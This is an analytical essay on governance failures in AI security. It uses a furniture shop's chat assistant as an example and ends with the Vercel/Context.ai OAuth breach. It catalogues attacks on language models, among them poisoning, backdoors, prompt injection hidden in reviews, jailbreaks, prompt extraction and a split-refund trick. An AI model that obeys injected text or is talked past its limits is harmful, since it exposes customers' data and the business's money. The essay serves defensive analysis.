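# Governance failures in AI security, from training to runtime

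## AI security risk and the stages of an AI system's life

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, and the data and tools they reach, from loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, treats this work as part of cybersecurity. It differs from other cybersecurity work because a model learns from data and takes instructions in ordinary language, so a person who can slip material into the data, or text into the conversation, may change what the system does without touching its code. An organisation that builds or uses AI must therefore decide who may supply data, what the system may reach and who checks it before release. Those decisions, along with the related duties, rules and checks, make up its governance. A governance failure is a security loss made possible or worse by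 a duty, rule or check that was missing, unenforced or assigned to no one. A common claim is that such failures explain more AI security incidents than attackers' skill does.

The three properties in the definition are older than AI, but they apply to it too. Suppose an online furniture shop runs a customer-service chat assistant that answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and grants small refunds. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". The assistant breaches confidentiality if it gives one customer's address to another. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information, and for an AI system it extends to the model's behaviour. A customer who talks the assistant into granting a refund that the shop's rules forbid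 has compromised its integrity. Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker can disrupt it by flooding the assistant with enormous requests until the chat window stops answering or the computing bill forces the shop to switch the assistant off.

### Security, safety and attacks that use AI

AI safety is a neighbouring field, and people often use the two names for the same thing. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate them by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. They use message transmission to show why problems that look alike can need different tools. A sender can guard against noise on the line by attaching a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental damage. A checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because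 that person can compute a new one. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may behave safely in normal traffic and still be open to remote hacking, while a medical model's records may be secure even though its bias harms patients. The furniture shop has a safety problem if its assistant invents a 90-day returns policy when nobody is trying to trick it.

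The usage of "safety" and "security" is not settled. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) add accountability to their definition of security, reasoning that people must answer for systems that act with their permissions. The two fields also overlap in practice. An attacker who hijacks a car can cause a crash, and a model that relies too readily on its input is easier to manipulate.

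The definition that Lin and colleagues propose requires an adversary, which makes it too narrow for a study of governance. It excludes cases such as an employee mistakenly putting customer records on a public web page, even though the records are still exposed. OpenSSF's description of confidentiality doesn't mention an attacker, and it makes more sense to follow that older usage and count a loss as a security loss whoever caused it.

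Using AI to attack other people is also a separate subject. The preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in December 2025, lists three tasks for organisations: securing their AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. Only the first is AI security in the sense above. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write convincing fraud emails may do great harm without compromising any AI system.

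### Four sources of risk

Technical attacks are the most familiar source of loss. Someone manipulates the system or breaks into it, for instance by hiding an instruction in a product review that the assistant will read. Data can also be exposed without a skilled attack, as when the shop keeps old customer chats in an online folder that anyone with the link can open. User behaviour covers what people do with AI tools during ordinary work, usually in good faith. For example, an employee with a long complaint to answer pastes it, bank details included, into a chatbot that the shop never approved. Governance lapses arise earlier, as when the shop connects its assistant to the refund system without making anyone responsible for setting an upper limit on refunds.

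A lapse is a standing condition that may do no harm for years, until it combines with an event such as an attack or a careless upload. Lapses are therefore easy to find in almost any organisation after almost any incident, and it takes a strict test to tell which ones contributed to the loss.

This working division is not an official standard, and published schemes divide the field differently. OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, publishes the AI Exchange, a free reference on threats and controls that more than 170 authors maintain. Its opening section, the *AI Security Overview*, lists seven risk areas. One is governance and accountability, which covers unknown AI use and unclear ownership, and another is sensitive data exposure. Shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval or knowledge, shares an area with ready-made and externally hosted models. Chang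 and colleagues graded several schemes on seven dimensions, including supply chain and coverage of the whole lifecycle, and found gaps in all of them except their own, which is Cisco's. Cisco sells security products, so its full marks deserve little weight, but the gaps in the other schemes are real enough that nobody should expect one agreed list.

### The assistant in training, deployment and runtime

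The furniture shop rents and adapts a large language model, which is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce new text.

The training stage involves two sets of data. The supplier gathered the general training text, much of it from the internet, and holds both that text and the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The shop sees neither. The shop's data team holds an archive of past support chats, full of names, addresses and complaints. It uploads a selection to the supplier's fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on those chats, so the supplier then holds a copy of them too. OWASP describes fine-tuning a hosted model as a case of shared responsibility. This is accurate, but it also means that each side can assume the other has checked the data. The permissions that matter at this stage are those that let people open the archive or start a training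 run. The supplier decides what goes into the general model. The head of data should decide which chats the shop uploads, though in a busy firm a junior analyst may end up deciding by default.

Deployment begins when the shop turns the adapted model into a product. Engineers write the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. They connect the assistant to the help pages, the order database and the refund tool, and give it its own account and permissions. The supplier still controls the model, but the shop alone decides how far these connections reach. OWASP frames the security question as what the model can "read, disclose, modify, or trigger, and with whose privileges". If the engineers index the whole shared drive to save time, a customer's question can pull up a document that only managers should see, because the search index behind such a system rarely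 enforces the access rules of the original files. Someone must then approve the release, perhaps a security officer or perhaps the head of customer service, who wants the assistant live before the holiday rush. The release may need fresh approval later, because a new prompt, tool or model version can invalidate earlier tests.

At runtime, customers supply most of the data. Each message, along with any order details the system adds, reaches the supplier in readable form because the model couldn't process it otherwise. The contract and settings determine what the supplier logs and how long it keeps those logs. OWASP notes that a supplier may still protect the data better than the business using its model could. The shop keeps its own chat logs and still controls the assistant's permissions, but the model's output now determines which order the system looks up and which refund it pays, often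 without a person approving each step. People decide only whether anyone reads the logs, who may narrow the permissions and who can turn the assistant off.

If the shop had instead downloaded a model and run it on its own machines, it could have kept customers' messages there. But it would also have had to verify that the model file was genuine, isolate the model, patch the software around it and keep it running. Real products often combine the two arrangements, so OWASP advises recording responsibility for each component separately. When a supplier operates a control that the customer cannot, the customer should require it in the contract and check the evidence that it is in place.

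The three stages are a simplification. ETSI uses five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, which covers disposing of data and models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, uses only two, training and deployment, and its deployment stage includes everything that happens while the model is in use. Separating deployment from runtime is useful for governance because it isolates the period in which somebody can still refuse to release the system.

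### What attackers want

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by the attacker's goal. Three goals apply to every kind of AI. An availability breakdown denies other users timely and reliable access. An integrity violation makes the system perform against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants, such as the forbidden refund. A privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted information, which may be training data, the model's weights or documents that the assistant can look up. Security specialists would normally call this last goal a breach of confidentiality, but researchers who study attacks on machine learning have tended to say "privacy" for both personal data and trade secrets.

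The fourth goal, misuse enablement, is specific to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The attacker gets around restrictions that the owner placed on the system, for example to make the furniture assistant write malicious software. This goal fits awkwardly with the classical three because the shop has lost no data and the chat window still works, so arguably only the integrity of the restrictions has suffered. Getting past the restrictions is an attack on the AI system, but using the software against others afterwards is not.

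The main attack types are these.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Places material in training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chose | Training |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters directly, or supplies a model with altered ones | Training |
| Backdoor poisoning | Trains in a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern | Training, then runtime |
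| Evasion | Changes an input slightly so that the model misjudges it | Runtime |
| Direct prompt injection | Types text that the model wrongly treats as an overriding instruction | Runtime |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides such text in a document, web page or email that the model will process | Runtime |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so as to get past restrictions on the model's output | Runtime |
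| Prompt extraction | Gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions | Runtime |
| Training data extraction | Prompts a generative model into reproducing data it learned from | Runtime |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | Runtime |
| Model extraction | Learns a model's design or parameters by querying it | Runtime |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that consume unusual amounts of computation | Runtime |

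The same attack can serve different goals, and prompt injection, direct or indirect, can serve all four. An attacker's options depend more on access than on goals. Vassilev and colleagues list the relevant kinds of access for generative AI: influence over training data, the ability to send queries, influence over documents that the model will read, and the ability to change the model itself. The furniture shop lets anyone who opens its chat window send queries. If the assistant reads product reviews, the shop also lets reviewers influence what the model reads.

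Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, and that most defences have been adopted because they seem to work. An organisation that cannot rule out a successful attack has to rely more on limiting what the attack could reach, and setting those limits is part of its governance.

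The taxonomy also excludes conventional cyberattacks, which it leaves to other reference works, and failures that involve no adversary. It therefore does not cover a break-in at the platform that runs a model, a thief who uses a stolen password to copy the shop's chat archive, or the employee with the unapproved chatbot.

### Where attacks enter

OWASP groups threats by how they reach the system. Development-time threats, typically data poisoning, arise while an organisation gathers data and trains or obtains a model. Input threats, such as prompt injection and evasion, come through ordinary use of the model. Conventional runtime threats reach the running system by other routes, as when an attacker steals customers' messages from a server. This last group covers part of what NIST's taxonomy omits, although OWASP, like NIST, concentrates on assets specific to AI and refers readers elsewhere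 for how to protect assets such as an ordinary user database.

The sorting is useful because attackers can cause the same loss in several ways. An attacker might get the shop's old chats by breaking into the training database or by questioning the finished assistant until it reveals them. Stronger database passwords would stop only the break-in. Some attacks need two methods in sequence. For example, an attacker breaks in to plant poisoned examples, waits for training to finish, and then sends the input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

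OWASP's three groups do not match the three stages. Two cover runtime and none covers deployment, presumably because attackers seldom act while a system is being approved. Yet the approval decision determines how much a later attack can reach. OWASP treats governance mainly as a set of controls that apply to every threat. That is reasonable in a manual for defenders, but counting threats by type does not show how often a missing control was to blame. Setting out the four sources at each of the three stages, as done here for the furniture shop, shows governance lapses alongside attacks.

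| Source of risk | Training | Deployment | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical attacks | Outsider plants false text in training data | Attacker tampers with a software add-on before installation | Customer talks the assistant into a forbidden refund |
| Exposed data | Chat archive sits in an open folder | Search index takes in managers' files | Chat logs reveal home addresses |
| User behaviour | Analyst copies chats to a personal laptop | Engineer pastes a password into the system prompt | Employee pastes a complaint into an unapproved chatbot |
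| Governance lapses | Nobody must record where data came from | Assistant goes live without a security review | Nobody has the job of reading the logs |

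## What counts as a governance failure

Calling a loss a governance failure means claiming that a particular gap helped cause it, since almost any organisation has lapses that played no part in the loss. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) gives a starting definition of governance failure as the inability of an organisation's governance mechanisms to "prevent, detect, attribute, or remediate" the cybersecurity risks that come with AI, including Shadow AI. Attributing an incident means establishing where it came from and who was responsible. Under this definition, the failure must originate in governance mechanisms and not in technical controls.

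The four verbs are useful because prevention is only part of the job. A shop that could not have kept an intruder out may still have let the leak run for three months because nobody read the logs. But the definition has a narrow base, since it was written for public bodies from published literature, with interviews and case studies left for later. It is also too broad. Any successful attack shows that an organisation was unable to prevent it, so under the word "inability" every such attack would count as a governance failure. Excluding technical controls doesn't solve this, because a technical control is often missing for a governance reason, as with the missing limit on the furniture shop's refunds.

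### A test with three questions

Under a stricter test, a loss is a governance failure only if three conditions hold for a specific control: someone had the authority to set or enforce it; that person knew of the risk, or a reasonably careful person could have known; and the control would have prevented or reduced the loss at a reasonable cost.

The answer to the authority question is still yes if the shop never gave anyone the job of limiting refunds, because its owner could have assigned it. Otherwise an organisation could excuse itself by leaving every duty unassigned. The answer changes when only the supplier can operate the control, as with the security of the servers that run the model. The shop is then responsible only for what it could have demanded in the contract or checked beforehand.

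Whether a firm counts as having known about a risk depends on the information available before the incident, such as published lists of attacks, warnings from the supplier, complaints from staff and the results of tests that a firm of that size would normally run. The standard lists include prompt injection, so the shop can't claim it didn't know about that kind of attack, though it might fairly say it didn't know about a trick that nobody had yet described.

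The cost question is partly arithmetic. Suppose the shop expects refund abuse to cost it $20,000 once every two years, or $10,000 a year on average. A daily cap that stops 90% of the loss saves $9,000 a year and takes an engineer one day to set up. Having staff approve every refund might stop 95%, saving $9,500 a year, but cost $40,000 in wages. On these invented figures, the missing cap is a governance failure and the missing approval step isn't. The shop must have been able to make the estimates in advance, and they should include customers' losses, even if the shop would never have to pay for them.

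*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) divides responsibility in a similar way: who can address a risk, who should, and whose inaction lets the harm happen. It leaves out knowledge of the risk because it asked experts who should deal with risks already on a list, but a judgment about a past incident has to consider who knew of the risk.

What the organisation had already done about the risk also matters. In the plainest case, it had no rule at all. The failure is harder to spot when a rule exists only on paper. The shop's handbook may require a manager to review the refund log every week even though no manager has ever opened the log, and an outsider who asks for the policy will receive a good one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how this can happen with AI agents, which are systems that act through tools. Supervisors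 who cannot see why an agent acts may carry out oversight procedures without having any control. The paper also identifies a disincentive to better governance, which leaves more detailed records that a regulator can use to establish liability.

An organisation may also enforce a rule that turns out to be inadequate. For example, a shop's software might block any refund above $50, but a customer could talk the assistant into forty refunds of $49. This loss would be a governance failure because splitting a payment to stay under a limit is an old trick that the shop should have foreseen. The same loss would not count as a governance failure if the method were new.

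Finally, the organisation may have accepted the risk knowingly. For example, the owner may read a memo about the unread logs, decide to launch before the holidays anyway, and set a date in January to revisit the decision. A loss in December would not normally be a governance failure, because someone with the authority to accept the risk did so after considering the relevant facts. It would be a failure if the person who signed lacked that authority, relied on an out-of-date assessment, or accepted a risk that fell mostly on customers who had no say.

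### Two cases that the test should be able to clear

A test that every organisation fails is no more useful than the word "inability". Suppose the software connecting the assistant to the order database contains an unknown flaw. An attacker discovers it one morning and has copied the shop's stored chats by the afternoon. Letting the attacker in was not a governance failure, because although the shop had the authority to install updates, no update existed and the shop could not have known about the flaw.

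The size of the loss may still have been a governance failure. Although the shop could not have known about this flaw, it could certainly have expected its software to have some. If it kept six years of chats when it needed six months, or gave the assistant an account that could read every order, inexpensive controls would have made the theft much smaller. Each control is judged separately, so the extent of a loss can be a governance failure even when the organization was not to blame for how the incident began.

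The other case is an employee who breaks a clear and enforced rule. The shop forbids staff to put customer data into outside chatbots, explains why, provides an approved tool that does the job, blocks the well-known chatbot sites on its network and follows up violations. One employee photographs the screen with a personal phone and uploads the picture. The shop had authority and knew somebody might do this. But the remaining controls, such as confiscating phones at the door, would cost a furniture business far more than they are worth, so the fault lies with the employee rather than the shop's governance.

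This depends heavily on the word "enforced". If half the team uploads pictures because the approved tool is too slow to get through the day's complaints, the shop has a rule but doesn't enforce it. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, argued that "errors are to be expected, even in the best organizations" (quoted in *It is time to talk about people*, an article on healthcare). An organisation that relies on nobody making a mistake is therefore missing a control, however clear its rule is.

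### Ten causes and three pathways

Salahuddin and colleagues also set out why such failures happen. They searched the literature for recurring mechanisms and kept those that were specific to AI and that they could attribute to an institution. They identified ten causes and grouped them into seven domains. Each domain is a part of an organisation where the causes arise and where someone would have to fix them.

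| Domain | Cause | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting conditions | Speed asymmetry | Staff adopt AI tools faster than the organisation can make rules |
| Governance and accountability | Governance vacuum | No unit's formal duties cover employees' use of AI |
| Procurement and vendors | Absent AI procurement policy | Buyers check price and the vendor's stability, but not training data or data retention |
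| | Supply chain exposure | A breach at one vendor reaches every client on its platform |
| Operations and security capacity | Capacity overload | Security teams have the staff for an earlier level of threat |
| | Alert fatigue | False alarms use up the time that analysts need for real ones |
| Workforce behaviour | Shadow AI | Employees send data to tools that nobody has approved or monitors |
| Data and sovereignty | Data sovereignty exposure | Data leave the jurisdiction in which the law requires them to stay |
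| Technical opacity | Opaque AI decisions | Nobody can reconstruct why a system produced an output |
| | Weak AI literacy | Staff accept outputs without scrutiny |

These ten problems differ in kind. Opacity is a property of the technology, Shadow AI is something employees do, and alert fatigue is a condition analysts develop. Each is a governance failure only when someone with authority could foresee the problem and has the means to reduce it. For example, an agency can't make a neural network easy to interpret, but it does choose whether to use one to decide who receives a benefit.

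The evidence behind the list is also weaker than it looks. For alert fatigue, Salahuddin and colleagues cite a relevant 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 66% of security operations teams could not keep pace with their alerts. But for weak AI literacy, they cite a finding by ISC2, a professional body, that 67% of organisations are short of security staff. A staff shortage is weak evidence of whether existing staff understand AI.

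The ten causes lead to harm along three pathways. On the accountability pathway, the vacuum, vendors without contractual duties and Shadow AI prevent an organisation from tracing an incident to its origin or to anyone answerable for it. On the resilience pathway, overloaded and tired analysts take longer to detect and respond to attacks, so intruders stay in its systems for longer. On the compliance pathway, data cross borders unnoticed and opaque systems leave no record of how they reached a decision, which exposes the organisation to liability under data protection law.

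The researchers argue that each pathway worsens the others. If nobody is responsible for an incident, nobody starts the response procedure. If the response team is overwhelmed, it can't do the monitoring that compliance requires. Compliance failures then take up management time needed for reform. This loop is plausible, but the researchers derived it by reasoning and did not trace it through an actual incident.

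### Speed asymmetry

Speed asymmetry is the gap between how fast individuals adopt AI and how fast institutions change their rules. An employee can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a policy, procurement standard or law takes months or years. Salahuddin and colleagues treat this as the master condition on their list. It does not cause any particular kind of failure by itself, but it gives every other cause more time to operate.

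Their main example is the UK Cabinet Office, which in 2023 warned civil servants not to enter sensitive official data into generative AI tools. They write that civil servants had by then been using the tools widely for months to draft policy and correspondence.

Delaying a rule on an unapproved tool can greatly increase exposure, because more employees may be using the tool each month. Suppose ten more employees take it up every month, and each pastes in twenty sensitive documents a month. Staff will have pasted in 4,200 documents after six months and 15,600 after twelve. Producing the rule in six months instead of twelve therefore cuts the exposure by almost three-quarters, assuming the rule works immediately.

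The researchers acknowledge that governance lagging behind technology is an old observation, and they compare Shadow AI with the years when employees began bringing their own phones to work. They add the name and a mechanism that could be measured, though they did not measure it themselves. Their contrast between adoption and governance is also somewhat unfair, because it compares the fastest kind of adoption with the slowest kind of governance. A legislature needs years, but a manager can send out a one-page interim rule the same day, and a network administrator can block a website in an hour.

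Speed asymmetry therefore explains a lapse but doesn't excuse it. In the first weeks after a new tool appears, an organisation may be able to say truthfully that it couldn't have known. After a year it can no longer say so, even if the full policy is still in committee, because an interim rule would have taken little effort. Public bodies have a better excuse than firms do, because fixed budget cycles, procurement rules and civil service protections slow them down, whereas the furniture shop has none of these constraints.

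### The governance vacuum

In a governance vacuum, nobody is in charge of a problem. In a typical public body, IT operations, cybersecurity, legal and procurement each have a formal mandate, but none of these covers what front-line employees do with AI tools. If a caseworker pastes a claimant's medical file into a free chatbot, procurement hasn't bought anything, IT hasn't installed anything because the chatbot runs in a browser, the cybersecurity team sees no intrusion, and nobody has asked the lawyers. Because the matter falls outside all four mandates, nobody investigates it or changes anything.

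Salahuddin and colleagues say the vacuum "is not negligence", because these mandates predate AI tools. This is fair to the four units but less fair to the organisation as a whole, because whoever draws up mandates can redraw them. They propose naming someone accountable for AI and extending a mandate to cover employees' use of it. A company's chief executive can do this in a day, but in a ministry it may take legislation, in which case part of the responsibility lies outside the organisation.

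There is some evidence of similar gaps in the private sector. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve AI companies on risk governance, based on named risk owners, committees, audits and board oversight. The median score was 20%, ranging from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. None of the twelve had a central function coordinating all AI risk management, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover how AI developers manage the risks of their own models, not how an organization manages a tool such as a caseworker's chatbot, and a company may have arrangements that its safety framework doesn't describe. Still, if AI companies also lack central coordination of AI risks, old civil service mandates can't be the only cause of the problem.

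### Where classifications put governance

The phrase "governance failure" has two quite different meanings, so figures on it may not be comparable. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects AI risks from existing classifications. The March 2026 version of this database, based at MIT, holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. "Governance failure" is a subdomain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, a domain that also covers job quality and the carbon footprint of data centres.

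The definition there refers to "inadequate regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms", and the longer description lists the difficulties of deciding who is legally liable when an AI system causes harm, making rules as fast as the technology changes, and regulating companies that know much more about their systems than regulators do. All three concern laws and public oversight, so the furniture shop's missing refund limit would not belong here. If it appeared anywhere, it would be under a separate subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks.

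Governance failure accounts for 4% of the risks in the repository and appears in 27% of the documents, compared with 7% and 34% for security vulnerabilities. These figures measure how often writers mention a risk, not how often it happens. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the same definition of governance failure. The company statements collected under it mostly concern regulation that lags behind AI or standards that differ from country to country.

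Security writers usually use "governance failure" to mean a failure in an organisation's own conduct. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) makes governance one of its ten categories and defines it by inadequate organisational structures, accountability, documentation and compliance processes. Eticas is a company that audits AI systems. The researchers compared each category with eighteen outside frameworks and found no match for governance in the MIT repository, whose own governance category apparently has only the name in common.

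Other schemes treat governance as part of managing risk rather than as a type of risk. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, has four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, and govern is meant to apply throughout the other three. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for the same agency, likewise puts cybersecurity governance at the centre of all risk management. OWASP's *General controls* presents governance as a family of measures, including an inventory of AI uses, assigned responsibilities and a security programme that covers models and training data. OWASP acknowledges that the broadest of these measures, the general AI programme, could be considered out of scope for cybersecurity, but includes it because it gets the other work started. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) also makes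 governance and oversight one of its four families of mitigations.

How a scheme classifies governance affects how incidents are counted. If governance is a category beside attacks, an analyst who must choose one label has to file the $49 refunds under one or the other. The refunds involved both an attack and a missing rule, and an analyst can record both if the scheme treats governance as a function or a set of controls. That treatment suits the study of security incidents better. The relevant conduct is that of the organisations that build or use the AI, and laws matter mostly through what they make those organisations do.

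### The objection from hindsight

This arrangement exposes the main weakness in the claim that governance explains most AI security incidents. An attack and a missing rule are causes at different levels, so both can explain the same breach, just as a house can burn down both because of a match and because it was made of wood. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise catalogues that list harms, the mechanisms by which they appear and their root causes as if they were the same sort of thing. Their own governance category seems open to the same criticism, because it consists largely of root causes but stands beside a category for security and misuse.

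Hindsight also makes it easy to call any successful attack a governance failure, because an investigator who knows how an attack went can always think of a rule that would have stopped it. A broad definition of governance has the same effect. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines AI governance as the rules, practices and technologies that guide AI throughout its life, and its survey of governance includes technical defences against manipulated inputs. It then traces the field's problems to the treatment of governance as an afterthought. If governance includes the defences, every successful attack is a governance failure by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim. Investigators who set out to look for management failings will also find some, because the assumptions in an accident model shape the procedure of an investigation and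 so influence its results (*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*).

Reason's work separates active failures, the errors and violations of people in direct contact with the work, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that earlier decisions left in the system. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* associates active failures with the sharp end of an organisation, which includes doctors, pilots and engineers, and latent conditions with the blunt end, which includes managers, regulators and governments. Latent conditions are also causes, though at a different causal level, and they persist. Punishing the employee who pasted in one complaint deals with that active failure, but other employees will have the same reason to do it until the organisation provides a decent approved tool.

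An incident doesn't have to be attributed to the attacker or the organisation alone. The claim about governance and attackers' skill can still hold if it means that ordinary, affordable governance would have stopped the actual attacker in most incidents. That would be false if most attackers were skilled enough to get past well-run organisations.

Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and the model as drawing attention to chance rather than deliberate action. Attackers act deliberately, so the model needs adjusting for security. If each of three independent defences has a hole one time in ten, a random hazard gets through all three one time in a thousand. An attacker who can make a thousand separate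 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A hole that stays open because nobody is responsible for it is even easier to exploit, since the attacker only has to find it. Latent conditions therefore probably matter more in security than in the accidents for which Reason devised the image.

None of this solves the hindsight problem, so investigators still need discipline in judging cases. The test helps because it limits them to what people could have known and afforded beforehand, and because it allows them to conclude that there was no governance failure, as with the unknown flaw and the employee with the phone. Comparing breached firms with similar firms that were not breached would help more. If 80% of breached firms had no policy on AI tools, we can conclude very little until we know the figure for the other firms. If it is also 80%, the missing policy may have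 had nothing to do with the breaches.

### Eticas's claim about real incidents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues make one of the strongest claims about governance, writing that it "is the primary failure mode in real incidents". They explain that AI systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before release, not because bias is unsolvable.

They base this claim on their experience. Eticas has assessed more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors, including healthcare, policing and finance, and the researchers describe their emphasis on organisational risks as "a stance grounded in audit experience". They give no count of incidents and no rule for deciding which failure in an incident was primary, and the audit data are proprietary. They have run their method from start to finish on privacy and on bias, using a public benchmark, but not on governance. Eticas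 also sells audits, which the paper discloses. Elsewhere, the paper makes the weaker claim that governance and process are where "many real failures actually originate". That is easy to believe, but the researchers would need figures to show that governance failures are "primary".

Audits are also a poor source for those figures. Auditors see only systems whose owners or regulators wanted an audit, and these may differ from the systems that attackers break into. Auditors also examine processes, so they will find gaps in processes. The discrimination example isn't about security. A fairness check before release could plausibly catch most cases of bias because bias, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to the check.

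In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) come closer to the kind of evidence the claim needs. They used automated keyword searches on 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, to look for signs that organisations had met nine duties under the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and European data protection law. They classed 77.1% of the incidents as non-compliant with the AI Act's requirement for monitoring after release because they found no evidence of it. Organisations' own monitoring had revealed only 24 of the incidents. Of those, 87.5% were at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

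The large percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. News reports about a failed AI system seldom describe how the company monitored it, so a missing keyword may mean only that the journalist didn't ask. Where data protection law applied, the researchers classified 92.2% of incidents as having insufficient evidence, and the same caution would have lowered the 77.1% figure. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so earlier incidents could not have breached it. The gap between 87.5% and 5.3% results partly from the method, because the researchers used how an incident came to light as one of their signs of monitoring.

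Most importantly for security, Mumtaz and colleagues removed cases of malicious misuse from their sample. Their study may show something about how organisations handle accidents, but it can't show whether governance or attackers' skill matters more in an attack. Settling that would take a sample that includes attacks, enough detail about each organisation to answer the three questions, and a group of similar organisations that escaped. Until such a sample exists, Eticas's statement is best read as the judgement of experienced auditors.

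## How attacks, exposed data, user behaviour and governance lapses combine in one incident

In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps for software developers, disclosed that an attacker had read secrets belonging to its customers. The attacker had come in through Context.ai, a small supplier of AI tools from which Vercel had bought nothing. Both companies published accounts of the breach, so we can trace how it spread from one to the other and who could have stopped it at each step. The break-in at Context.ai would not have reached Vercel's customers without exposed data, user behaviour and governance lapses.

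### OAuth grants as a route between companies

An OAuth grant connected the two companies. This is a user's permission for one application to act on that user's account in another without the password. Suppose an employee of the furniture shop wants an AI tool to write presentations from files in a work Google account. The tool sends the employee to Google, which checks the password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone, and then lists the permissions the tool requests, called scopes, such as reading files or sending email. If the employee agrees, Google gives the tool a token, which is a long string of characters. The tool stores the token and presents it whenever it accesses the account, so Google doesn't ask for the password again.

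This is safer than giving the tool the password, because a grant can be narrow and the employee can cancel it separately. But the supplier holds tokens for all its users, and a thief who copies them can do whatever the users allowed the tool to do. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that the tokens keep working after a password change, often have broad scopes, and are rarely reviewed once the user has agreed.

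Attackers had used this route before. In August 2025 they stole tokens from Salesloft, whose Drift product runs AI chatbots on company websites, and used them to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, a provider of customer-management software. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Google found that the copying lasted at least ten days and involved no flaw in Salesforce's platform. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who investigated for Google, then found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts on Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations, which Vercel also used.

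### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

In June 2025, Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite, a self-service consumer product in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications. In *Security Update* (2026), its statement on the breach, Context.ai said that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's own settings appeared to have let the employee do this. Neither company has said whether the employee had approval to use the tool, so it is unclear whether this was a case of Shadow AI.

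In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in the computing environment it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. Only in April did it learn, from information Vercel provided and further investigation of its own, that the intruder had probably also copied users' OAuth tokens.

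According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached an internal Vercel environment and eventually listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. Environment variables are named settings that a program reads when it runs. Developers commonly use them to store database passwords and the keys to paid services, including AI models.

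The attacker could read only the variables that customers had not marked "sensitive". Once a customer saved a sensitive variable, nobody could view its value again, although the customer's program could still use it. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* reported at the time that Vercel had no evidence that the attacker had read any sensitive variables. The bulletin calls the others "non-sensitive", which is misleading because customers had simply not marked them, and they could include live database passwords.

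Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19. It first warned what it called a limited subset of customers, then found a small number of additional accounts in a wider search of its logs. It has not published a total. In the same search, it also found some compromised accounts that it considers unrelated to the breach. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026.

### Inferences and the seller's claims

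How the intruder first got into Context.ai is less certain. *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*, by the security company Hudson Rock, traces the intrusion to February 2026, when a Context.ai employee's computer was infected with Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords and other login data. According to the computer's logs, the employee searched for and downloaded cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of such infections. Hudson Rock had no record of any other infected Context.ai employee and concluded that this infection was the likely origin.

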